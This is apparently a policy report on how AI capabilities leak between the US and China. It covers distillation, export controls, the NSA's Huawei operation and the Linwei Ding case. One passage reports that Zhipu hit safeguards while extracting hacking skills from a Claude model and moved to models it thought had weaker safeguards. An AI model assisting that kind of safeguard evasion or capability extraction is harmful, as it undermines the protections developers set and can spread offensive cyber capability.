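Lambert and CNAS agree that Chinese developers also benefit because American companies generate the training data on their own chips, which leaves the Chinese developers' chips free for other work. CNAS adds that once one Chinese developer has absorbed a skill and published its model, others in China can freely learn from it. Chinese companies therefore probably acquire particular skills sooner and more cheaply than they otherwise would. This doesn't settle whether a country that relies on copying can ever overtake the one it copies, and the Shanghai researchers themselves warned that too much distillation could stifle original work.

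Distillation can limit an American lead only after a company sells access to its model, whereas a spy inside the company might steal the weights months before release. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. An American company that kept its best model for its own researchers could therefore build a lead that distillation would not shorten.

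### Why no one accuses Americans of the same thing

American developers sell access to their models to the public, and they have tried to exclude Chinese competitors without giving up that business. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and American developers' terms of service have long forbidden customers to use a model's answers to build a competitor. But a ban on direct sales leaves plenty of demand for resellers. CNAS found that the leading reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites had made more than 50,000 sales. Many of these resellers' customers want help with ordinary work, which makes it harder to identify the ones who are copying the model.

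In the other direction, an American developer can run a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines and collect as many answers as it likes. The Chinese company cannot count them. The lack of Chinese accusations is therefore poor evidence that Americans don't learn from Chinese models.

The leading American companies also have less reason to copy foreign models while their own are better. They routinely use their strongest models to train smaller, cheaper ones, and a weaker foreign model would usually be less useful for this.

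Anthropic's accounts of individual campaigns suggest that both quality and ease of access influence which models Chinese companies copy. MiniMax switched to the newest Claude model as soon as it could. Zhipu first tried to copy hacking skills from Fable, ran into its safeguards, and moved to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees chose these models because they thought their safeguards were weaker.

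An American company could close this route almost completely if it stopped letting outside developers connect their software to its models. Lambert doubts any leading company will do this soon, because selling this access is too important to their business.

### What the new defences achieved

Anthropic has tried less drastic measures. It trains smaller models, called classifiers, to recognise extraction attempts, and blocks the requests they catch. It bans suspicious accounts or asks their owners to prove who they are. Customers also see a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full trace, which makes the text less useful for training other models.

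Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) says early evidence suggests that the company's latest methods have reduced the data copiers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic, quoted in The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, also described this result as a 10- to 100-fold reduction in the number of reasoning tokens extracted. The company says its classifiers block fewer than 0.1 percent of harmless requests. These are all Anthropic's own figures, and the October press reports that repeated them mention no independent check.

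Anthropic says its defences have meant turning away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The amount of traffic lends some support to the higher estimates of how many tokens were used for copying, although much of the traffic from resellers is ordinary use.

A 99 percent fall might also leave copiers with more data than the figure suggests. If the highest estimate of what Alibaba collected in three months is right, about 38 billion tokens would remain, nearly twice the Olmo 3 fine-tuning set. The same fall from the estimate of 151 billion would leave 1.5 billion, a reduction Alibaba would notice. Anthropic can measure only the copying it detects on its own systems. If copiers have moved to other American models, as Zhipu did earlier in the year, the total flow of capability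 to China may have fallen by much less.

For this reason CNAS wants American companies to share warning signs with each other, and asks the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that this would not break competition or privacy law. It also wants the government to sanction resellers first, and then Chinese developers if they persist. The government has hesitated to go that far. In June it reportedly planned to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, but did not follow through, Lawfare noted. On 23 July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions and blacklisting would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

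## What China's controls keep in and what its developers publish

China's government restricts foreign takeovers, the travel of some AI staff and the export of some technology. But the companies under these restrictions also give away models that American businesses use every day. The Chinese sector is therefore only partly closed, whereas the openness view assumes that outsiders have trouble reaching Chinese AI.

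### Laws and export rules

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies either cannot export or can export only with a licence. Its legal basis is the Foreign Trade Law and regulations on technology trade, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). On 16 October 2026, the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Under the proposal, a developer would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of any model that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights file), or ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures.

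By 20 October no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The largest had used about a fifth of the computation needed to reach it. Only four had passed the second. The third is vague because the draft names no ranking body, and a top-ten place on a single measure, such as usage, could be enough. Officials would therefore have wide discretion over which models need a licence.

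So far, the new rules mainly require companies to report exports. The licence requirement was still a proposal when Akin described it on 20 November, but a duty to register exports of the 40 technologies took effect on the day of the announcement. It applies when a Chinese company sells such technology to a foreigner, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, distinguishes registration from licensing because registration is meant to show the government what is leaving and to guard against risks.

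The draft would also let foreigners keep using a restricted model through an app or a paid connection, though installing it on servers abroad would count as an export. It would exempt AI technology that is already public through an open release or a paper. ChinaTalk notes that this exemption gives companies a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final.

China separately regulates the transfer of sensitive data abroad, and the draft would also cover models trained on that data. It would ban exports of models trained on what regulators call "core data" and require a licence for those trained on "important data". Jincheng Tongda & Neal points out that a company might need a licence to give a foreign customer a model's weights even if none of the training data left China. One exception would cover models whose training data included no more than 0.1 percent important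 data, if the developer meets further conditions.

Two older laws deal with spying more directly. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work" (Fedasiuk 2026, *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*). This gives the Chinese state access to what its companies know, but it does nothing to stop foreigners from getting it. The revised Counter-Espionage Law of 2023 does more to stop them because it widened the definition of espionage beyond state secrets, which makes it riskier for anyone in China to pass technical information to a foreigner.

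### Manus and the restrictions on travel

China's firmest known action concerned Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Manus began in China and moved to Singapore, and in December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. The Commerce Ministry reviewed the purchase, China's main economic planning agency led a security review, and the government ordered Meta to undo the deal. According to ChinaTalk, the draft catalogue would turn this decision into a general rule. Selling control of a listed technology to a foreigner would require a licence, even if the company had first moved abroad.

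The government also seems to restrict the travel of leading AI staff, though much of the evidence comes from unnamed sources. In March 2025 it reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States over concerns about data leaks, theft and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported, in an article The Straits Times carried as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval for any trip abroad. Officials reportedly choose people for their importance to the country, not just their rank. Bloomberg's sources could not say how many staff this affects. By September the requirement also covered some spouses and children, according to The Business Times'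 *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026).

State-owned enterprises hold their senior executives' passports. Bloomberg describes a need for travel approval at private AI companies but does not mention passport confiscation.

Under a published rule in force since 15 September 2026, the government can ban people from leaving China if it thinks they endanger the country's "industrial or technological security", according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans* (Pandey, 2026) reports that this includes people who break the rules on exporting technology. The rule does not prove that the separate approval system Bloomberg describes exists, but it makes the reports of that system easier to believe. The authorities had already barred two of Manus's founders from leaving while investigating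 the company's sale, according to the Financial Times.

### What Chinese developers give away

After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, many Chinese laboratories built their first models on Llama, which Meta had published. Within three years, developers elsewhere were building on Chinese models instead. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond DeepSeek* that by September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. That month, 63 percent of new adapted models on the site were based on Chinese models. More than a dozen Chinese organisations were publishing powerful models, often on generous terms. DeepSeek limited large-scale commercial use of the V3 model it released in December 2024, but a month later it let anyone use, change and share R1.

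Chinese developers publish models that rival leading American ones at some tasks. Within a day of its release in July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for one kind of programming, according to The Wire China (2026). A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete hacking tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release only five months earlier, so the finding suggests that Zhipu made public a capability Anthropic had chosen to withhold.

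Publishing a model's weights also reveals its structure, and Chinese developers explain many of their methods in papers. DeepSeek's releases of December 2024 and January 2025 introduced a particularly effective form of "mixture of experts", a design that saves computing power by using only part of the model at each step. American laboratories can use such ideas in their own, larger training runs.

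American companies use the finished models heavily. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to many different models, sent 60 percent of its American traffic to open-weight models in August 2026, most of them Chinese. The share for the whole country could be lower, because OpenRouter's customers may be unusually keen on cheap models. It could also be higher, because OpenRouter's figures leave out companies that run the models on their own machines.

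According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb told US House committees that it uses customised Qwen models on servers in the United States to summarise about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash has used 25 families of Chinese models, and neither company has paid any Chinese developer.

This use saves American businesses money, but summarising support calls does not help an American laboratory build a better model. The programming tool Cursor is a clearer case of capability transfer, because its maker built its own coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought Cursor in August 2026. Cursor has since told the committees that it may phase out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

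The committees also claim that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. If so, some of the capabilities American companies get by downloading free Chinese models originally came from American ones.

### Whether China will go on publishing

By April 2026, Alibaba had for the first time kept its best model private. Because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing theirs, Graham Webster, who worked on *Beyond DeepSeek*, saw Alibaba's choice as a business decision and not a government order. Reuters then reported that the Commerce Ministry had met leading developers to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. In Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, Webster called the report suggestive but inconclusive, since its sources did not know whether any limits would take effect. In July,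 President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source".

October's draft rules alarmed foreign users, but the ministry also proposed automatic approval for some open releases. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV soon announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission for open release and for licensing abroad. The Next Web reported the announcement but had not verified it (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is showing it can cut off the supply but is not doing so.

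By mid-November developers were holding more back. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced their new models' ability to attack computer systems. They connect these changes with the proposed ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, though a company might also make such changes out of ordinary caution.

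Zhipu had expected to release GLM-5.5 in November but may not do so until 2027, apparently because of new American limits on renting advanced chips abroad, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A late release would therefore not by itself show that Beijing had intervened.

### What stays secret

Even the Chinese developers that publish the most usually withhold their training data, data-preparation software and training code. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 can run it, adapt it and study its structure, but does not learn exactly how Moonshot made it. Outsiders also cannot download models that Moonshot is still testing. Work for the state is even less accessible, and the draft would ban exports of high-performance agents built for defence, core government systems or critical infrastructure.

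China's controls protect this material best against recruiters, buyers and careless conversation. An engineer who cannot easily travel is less likely to reveal too much at a foreign conference and is harder for an American company to hire. However, Bloomberg notes that ambitious engineers may leave China earlier in their careers, before they are important enough to need permission.

The travel controls should also make it harder to recruit a spy. Foreign intelligence officers often find it safer to meet an informant outside the informant's country, and the official who approves a trip can ask its purpose. Export licences don't protect against an informant who stays in the country or an employee who secretly sends files abroad, because neither will apply for one.

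### How well Chinese developers defend it

Hackers can also steal from Chinese AI companies without entering the country. Whether they succeed depends largely on a company's own defences, and the little that is publicly known about these is unflattering. In January 2025 DeepSeek made the basic mistake of leaving one of its databases exposed to the internet. But it was a small company just becoming world-famous, and the mistake is weak evidence of how it protects its unreleased weights now.

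Secrets can also leave China without a hacker's help, as would have happened if Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic claimed. About two weeks after that claim, Gizmodo reported that China's internet regulator was investigating both companies over it, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни* (2026). This suggests that the government takes such leaks seriously but does not always prevent them.

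Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than other Chinese developers on foreign data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. If they train new models there, their unreleased weights and training code stay for weeks in facilities that other companies may run, in countries where Chinese police have no authority. The new American limits could force this training back into China, which would slow Chinese developers down but might also make their secrets harder for American agencies to reach.

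Chinese developers are harder to visit, hire from and buy than American ones, but there is no good public evidence that they are harder to hack.

### Which country is the open one

Most leading Chinese developers give away what the best-known American laboratories keep private, so for published models the usual labels of an open America and a closed China are the wrong way round. The openness view can still be right about unreleased models, training methods and state projects, but it needs evidence about those in particular, not just a general contrast between an open society and a closed one.

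China's controls have also tightened as its models have improved. The travel advice, the Manus decision and the draft catalogue all date from 2025 or 2026. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a Chinese state media article, quotes analysts who say the catalogue needs updating because China used to depend on foreign technology and now also exports its own. Under the leadership view, we would expect a country that is catching up to tighten its controls in this way. The two security laws are older and fit the openness view better.

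If China took the lead, open release could limit that lead much as theft would. If Chinese developers published each new model two months after finishing it, American companies would never be much more than two months behind, even without stealing anything. But a country can't stop its rival from stealing just by deciding to, whereas Chinese developers could stop publishing with their next model, and the government is now writing rules that could make them stop. They would have the most reason to stop if they built a model that promised a decisive advantage.

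## What American intelligence could take from Chinese developers

If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, the United States could still try to steal them. To shorten a Chinese lead that way, American agencies would have to infiltrate a Chinese developer, take unreleased weights or training secrets, and pass them to someone able to build on them. The public evidence that they could get in is much stronger than the evidence that anyone would use what they took.

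### The Huawei operation

The best-documented American operation against a Chinese technology company began in early 2009, when the NSA targeted Huawei, a maker of telephone and internet equipment. The public learned of it five years later from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. *N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security Threat* (Sanger and Perloth, 2014) reports that the agency got into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, learned how its largest routers and switches worked, and monitored its executives. The German magazine Der Spiegel found that the NSA had also copied Huawei's email archive and source code, according to the Associated Press article *Report says NSA targeted Chinese tech giant Huawei* (2014). The Christian Science Monitor's *Snowden documents reveal NSA infiltrated servers of Chinese telecom giant* reports that the agency also copied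 internal training documents for engineers, and that its staff had more data than they knew what to do with.

Huawei's source code and its engineers' training documents were its closest equivalents to an AI developer's training code and research notes. The operation is therefore strong evidence that American agencies could once take technical secrets from an important Chinese company. It is weaker evidence about what they can do today, because Snowden's leak gave every large Chinese company a reason to improve its security.

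The NSA wanted the material so it could look for links between Huawei and the Chinese military and spy through the equipment Huawei sold to other countries. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it gave the source code to an American manufacturer. An agency might similarly copy a Chinese AI model to learn its weaknesses, since foreign companies and governments use Chinese models too.

### What China accuses American agencies of

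In September 2022, Chinese investigators accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does aerospace and military research. In December 2024, China's national centre for cyber incidents, CNCERT, said a suspected American intelligence agency had stolen trade secrets from an advanced materials institute and a large company in "smart energy and digital information" (CyberScoop, *Chinese cyber center points finger at U.S. over alleged cyberattacks*). In April 2025, China named alleged NSA agents (Chen, Lee and colleagues, *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*). That October, the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of stealing information from the phones of staff at the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's official time (Fortune, 2025). The ministry said it had "irrefutable evidence" and that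 the NSA had also got into the centre's computers (Bloomberg Law, *China Says It Found Evidence of US Cyber Attack on State Agency*, 2025).

The December 2024 accusation matters most for AI because it concerns commercial technology. CNCERT later said that 4.98 gigabytes were stolen from the institute and 1.03 gigabytes from the company, including data on projects in development, according to Global Times' *Two investigative reports show recent cyberattacks on Chinese tech firms* (2025). Five gigabytes is far too little for a large model's weights, but plenty for the code and documents that record a developer's methods.

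It is hard to know whether any of this happened. A February 2024 study by Dakota Cary of the American security company SentinelOne found almost no technical evidence for China's accusations. Until 2023, Chinese security companies mostly recycled leaked American documents. Fewer than a third of the nearly 150 citations in one industry review were to Chinese companies' work. From mid-2023, state media carried new accusations with no published analysis. Cary connects the campaign to politics. It followed a July 2021 joint statement in which the US, the UK and the EU condemned Chinese hacking. Global Times mentioned the NSA twice in 2021, but linked it to hacking 24 times in 2022. Antiy, one of the Chinese companies whose work Cary assessed, replied with *Fight Against the Bald Eagle in the Fog*.

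Cary thinks the evidence is missing probably because China's secrecy laws stop companies from publishing it. If so, the lack of published evidence is a poor guide to whether the intrusions took place. The Huawei documents make such operations plausible in general but don't confirm any particular accusation.

CNCERT's January 2025 reports contain more detail than the accusations Cary studied, including dates, network addresses and the amounts of data taken. But a detailed account of an intrusion may not establish who was responsible. The German foreign policy institute DGAP also warns that China sometimes uses technical evidence to spread disinformation.

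None of these accusations names an AI developer as the victim, and no public Chinese claim of that kind seems to have appeared in 2026. On 27 July, China's commerce ministry instead claimed that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. The ministry named no companies and gave no figures in the reported statement. The alleged distillation may also be legal, since several Chinese developers let anyone use and adapt their models.

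The ministry was responding to an American threat of sanctions. That would have been a good time to reveal an American break-in at DeepSeek or Alibaba, if the government had found one and was willing to embarrass the company. Its silence is slight evidence that it had not found one, though a break-in could have gone undetected.

### Recruiting people who know the methods

Some of the most valuable training knowledge is in researchers' heads, so American intelligence would need informants as well as hackers. Its record with informants in China is poor. According to press reports, Chinese counterintelligence dismantled much of the CIA's network there from 2010 onwards, killing or imprisoning more than a dozen informants in about two years. Replacing such informants can take many years.

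The CIA has evidently kept trying. SentinelOne notes that from mid-2023 the Ministry of State Security published accounts of four alleged foreign spies, three of them said to be working for the United States. American officials privately confirmed one of those three to reporters. We can't tell from these cases how many spies China failed to catch. Still, an American officer looking for a Chinese researcher who will talk faces much more danger than a Chinese officer doing the same at a San Francisco party. The United States can probably steal Chinese developers' files more easily than it can learn what their engineers know but have not written down.

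IAPS notes that the logic of AI deterrence could also apply if China led and the United States were behind. American agencies would then need to see into Chinese projects, and IAPS does not separately argue that they could. It does suggest that a chip shortage might keep China uncompetitive even if it had the same models as the United States. The United States would not face that shortage, so an American agency would have more difficulty stealing a Chinese model than running it.

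### What American rules allow

When the Huawei operation became public, an NSA spokeswoman said the agency did not steal trade secrets for American companies or give them intelligence to make them more competitive. President Obama had written this rule into a directive, PPD-28, two months earlier, and President Biden repeated it in Executive Order 14086 in 2022. Both let agencies collect foreign companies' trade secrets only to protect the national security of the United States or its allies and partners. According to The Christian Science Monitor, officials also told reporters that they might collect data on foreign companies when preparing sanctions or judging a country's economic prospects.

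The rule therefore restricts why an agency steals and who benefits, but allows almost any target. The NSA could copy an unreleased Chinese model to test whether it can help design weapons, but could not give the model to OpenAI to help the company win customers.

In September 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property to give its companies a competitive advantage. The agreement doesn't cover theft for national security, and almost any leading AI model has military uses, so either government could claim that it stole one for that purpose. The agreement also covers only theft by computer, so it doesn't apply to an informant who photographs a document.

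Schneier (2014), in *NSA Hacks Huawei*, quotes Jack Goldsmith calling the US promise not to steal for American companies "self-serving hairsplitting". Goldsmith has a point, since a country whose companies lead gives up little by making that promise. But the rule still keeps most stolen material away from the companies that could use it.

American officials have at least considered what they might do if the country fell behind. In 2009 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence studied how its agencies might need to work by 2025, and The Intercept later published the secret results as *Quadrennial Intelligence Review Final Report, 2009* (2014). In two scenarios the United States lost its technological edge. The planners' response, "Technology Acquisition by All Means", combined open sources with informants and hacking to obtain foreign research. In their example, India and Russia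 approach a breakthrough in superconductors, and American intelligence disrupts their work and then considers "whether and how its findings would be useful to U.S. industry".

That last step is hard to reconcile with the NSA's public promise. But the planners were exploring possible futures and described the idea as a precaution for unlikely conditions. Their report shows that officials could imagine dropping the usual restraint if the country lost its lead, which fits the leadership view, but not that they ever did so. A statute published by GovInfo has since required reports on the critical technologies in which hostile countries match the United States or are about to, so the government should notice if AI becomes one of them.

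### The missing recipient

If the NSA obtained Alibaba's best unreleased model, it could study the model and perhaps use it to read Chinese documents. But this would improve the next American model only if someone carried out a large training run that used what Alibaba had learned, and the American organisations that do such runs are private companies.

The rule on commercial espionage is an obstacle to giving American companies material stolen from Chinese developers, as is the problem of choosing between competitors that Goldsmith and Russell described. A company that accepted the material would also risk lawsuits if the theft came out. It would gain very little for now, because American companies have better models of their own and can download most Chinese ones for free. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says China can "never get ahead" in AI as long as it distils American models,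 according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*, and an official who believes that will see few Chinese secrets worth stealing.

The exception is a training method that Chinese developers have kept secret, which American companies could use on their much larger stock of chips. An agency might pass on the essentials without handing over a file, by warning American developers that a Chinese laboratory can now train a certain kind of model with a third of the usual computing power. Knowing that this is possible would give researchers a much better idea where to look, but they would still have to work out the method themselves, so the benefit would come late.

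Equal skill at stealing would therefore not produce equal leakage. Even if the two-way view is correct about who breaks into whom, leakage could still limit only one country's lead.

A government AI project would remove most of the obstacle. Its researchers could use a stolen Chinese method for military purposes under the national security exception, and the government would not have to choose which private company received it. However, the project would probably borrow staff and data centres from those companies, and it would be difficult to keep returning staff from taking what they had learned back with them.

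If China took the lead, a stolen Chinese model would be better than anything American companies had, and officials could argue that helping those companies catch up was a matter of national security. But the companies would have to wait while officials decided. If China were six months ahead and the NSA could steal each new model within a month, theft alone would seem to cut the lead to one month. If officials then took four months to agree who could have the model and under what conditions, the lead would be five months. Officials would get faster with practice, but the first stolen model might be the most important one.

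### Whether AI makes break-ins easier

The United States has most of the best AI models, which can now do part of a hacker's work. If AI did half the work of a standard state hacking operation, an agency could run twice as many with the same staff, and Chinese developers might be among the new targets.

The same models help defenders, who can use them to find weaknesses before a spy does. American developers have the best models first, often months before release, which gives them a head start in checking their own systems. An AI lead could therefore make a country both better at stealing secrets and harder to steal from. Secrets would then tend to flow to the leading country, which is the opposite of what the leadership view predicts.

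Recent evidence suggests the advantage may not last. Zhipu reportedly matched Mythos Preview at building hacking tools within about five months. Defenders are also slower than attackers because they must test and install every repair, while an intruder needs only one unfixed weakness. Each new model may therefore bring a short period in which whoever has it can break into more places, before its rivals get a similar model and repair their systems. An agency that was ready could take a great deal in a few weeks, though it would still need a human informant for anything that nobody had written down.

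### What documents would settle it

The Huawei documents are useful because they identify the target, what the NSA took and what it wanted. For AI, an American list of intelligence targets that included DeepSeek or Alibaba would show intent. A dated record of the NSA copying unreleased weights would show access, and the time between the end of the model's training and that date would be the theft lag. Judging whether the theft shortened a lead would also require knowing who received the copy. If only analysts at the NSA and CIA did, that would mean the lack of an American developer to receive the weights was a real obstacle.

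Chinese files could be just as informative. The Ministry of State Security presumably writes its own assessments of what foreign spies have taken, and a confidential one would deserve more trust than a post on WeChat. The openness view would look much stronger if American records showed that the agencies had spent years trying to get into Chinese AI developers and obtained little, while breaking into other well-defended companies.

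Official disclosure will probably come too late to guide decisions about the race. The intelligence office marked its 2009 review for declassification in 2034. On the same 25-year schedule, a report written this year on an operation against a Chinese AI developer would stay secret until 2051. A leak could come sooner, but the Huawei operation took five years to reach the newspapers, about nine times the current American lead.

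## What the public record of AI theft can show

Until such documents come out, anyone studying which way AI secrets flow has to rely on the thefts that have become public. Most of those were by China, but if the two-way view is right, that is partly because thefts from American companies are more likely to come out.

### How a theft becomes public

A theft normally becomes public only if someone notices it, works out who was behind it and tells the public, or if somebody on the thief's side talks. The public learned about the NSA's operation against Huawei in the second way. Once someone has publicly identified the thief, a prosecutor may bring charges, which lets a court test the evidence.

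It is hard to say which country notices more thefts. China's monitoring of domestic communications should help it spot intruders, but the NSA is probably better than most intruders at hiding. Once noticed, thefts from American companies are more likely to become public. American agencies and security companies often name the government they think was behind an attack, whereas Chinese security companies have published much less evidence of their own.

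American prosecutors can publicly charge people they have little hope of arresting. Kim (2021), in *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions*, found 17 such defendants, all but one of Chinese descent.

Much of what outsiders know about hacking comes from security companies, which choose what to publish. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) examines what their public reports on cyber threats leave out. According to Cybers Guards' *Cyber security industry focus on high end economic espionage*, the study covered 629 commercial reports and 71 from independent research centres, published between 2009 and 2019. Only 82 of the commercial reports, or 13 percent, discussed a threat to civil society, and only 22 made one their main subject. The researchers conclude that companies favour threats to high-profile victims and neglect organisations that can't afford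 expensive protection. They did not study China, but the same reasoning suggests that Western security companies would publish little about a break-in at DeepSeek, which is unlikely to be a customer.

The public record also varies by the kind of leakage. It contains a lot about distillation, some about dishonest employees, and very little about hacking and informal conversation, though these may do more damage. Several American companies have published evidence of distillation from their request logs. An employee who copies files also leaves a log, and is usually within reach of the American police. A foreign hacker may stay hidden for years, and the victim may never learn which government sent him. A researcher who describes a training method over dinner leaves no record, and may not realise that he has leaked anything.

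### What unequal publicity does to the count

Suppose China and the United States each steal from the other 20 times. Half of the thefts from the United States become public, but only one in 20 of the thefts from China does. The public will know of 10 thefts by China and one by the United States, although both stole equally often.

The share of thefts that become public can be ten times higher in the United States than in China even if each step towards disclosure is only about twice as likely to succeed there. If Americans notice 80 percent of thefts, identify the thief in 80 percent of those and disclose 80 percent of what remains, about half become public (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). If the Chinese figure is 37 percent at each step, about one in twenty does.

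The ratio of known thefts equals the ratio of actual thefts multiplied by the ratio of the chances that a theft becomes public. So we can calculate how different those chances would have to be if both countries stole equally often.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, lists 224 reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. The count on the other side is about half a dozen, made up of Huawei and the victims of alleged American hacking that China has identified since 2022, so the ratio is roughly 37 to 1. If the two countries actually steal from each other equally often, a theft from the United States must be about 37 times as likely to become public as a theft from China. For example, if half of the thefts from the United States become public, only about one in 75 thefts from China does. A secretive government might keep the rest hidden, but that is a lot to assume.

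The comparison is very rough, because the two lists follow different rules. CSIS includes covert influence operations, which may involve no theft. It leaves out spying on American companies in China, most smuggling of controlled goods, and more than 1,200 lawsuits over intellectual property. A systematic search for Chinese accusations would find more than half a dozen. If it found 20, the ratio would fall to 11 to 1.

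Changes in disclosure can also look like changes in theft. An earlier edition of CSIS's *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022) dated 26 percent of its 152 cases to 2000–2009 and 74 percent to 2010–2020. It warned that the increase might partly reflect greater public attention and the American government's growing willingness to name China.

For AI developers alone, there are too few known cases for this calculation. The best-documented case is one engineer's theft from Google, and there is no proven American theft from a Chinese AI developer. If thefts in both directions were equally common and equally likely to become public, a single known case would have a 50% chance of being a theft from an American company, so chance could explain the record without any difference in detection.

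### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and spring 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips, the network cards that help them communicate, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, but the department does not mention model weights.

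While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, and then founded his own, Zhisuan. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors said he had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China, so that he would seem to be at the office. In late 2023 he applied to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he planned to help China match the international level in computing power.

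A grand jury indicted him in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets. Eleven months later, a new indictment charged him with seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan*. Economic espionage, unlike trade secret theft, requires intent to benefit a foreign government or its agents. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on all 14 counts, and an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

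Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on 20 August, less than seven months after the conviction, because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months minus one day in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and he must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution.

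The State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network, and he is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) counts five sanctioned Chinese entities in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google*. The sanctions don't fix the weaknesses in the espionage case, because the government can impose them without persuading a jury.

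The Ding case is good evidence that an insider could take valuable designs from a leading American developer for almost a year and use them to court Chinese investors, but it is weak evidence of theft by the Chinese state. It may not show that a Chinese developer gained anything, since Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes Ding's lawyers as saying that his startup, Zhisuan, is defunct.

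Ding may also be a poor guide to how a professional spy would operate. The trial evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, though at sentencing Chhabria called it a "systematic, brazen effort". Courts see only the thieves who get caught, who are probably less careful than the rest. Even in this case, 22 months passed between the first upload and the first indictment, more than three times the current American lead. If a theft today mattered to the race, the stolen material might be out of date before the case reached court.

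Similar cases exist outside AI. A jury convicted a laser specialist, Ji Wang, of economic espionage after he stole defence research from his employer and tried to start a business in China, according to the Department of Justice's *Fiber Laser Expert Convicted by Federal Jury of Economic Espionage*. But Kim found that in trade-secret cases, prosecutors accused 46 percent of defendants of stealing for someone in China and 42 percent of stealing for an American person or company. So news that an engineer has stolen secrets from an AI company is not by itself evidence of leakage to China.

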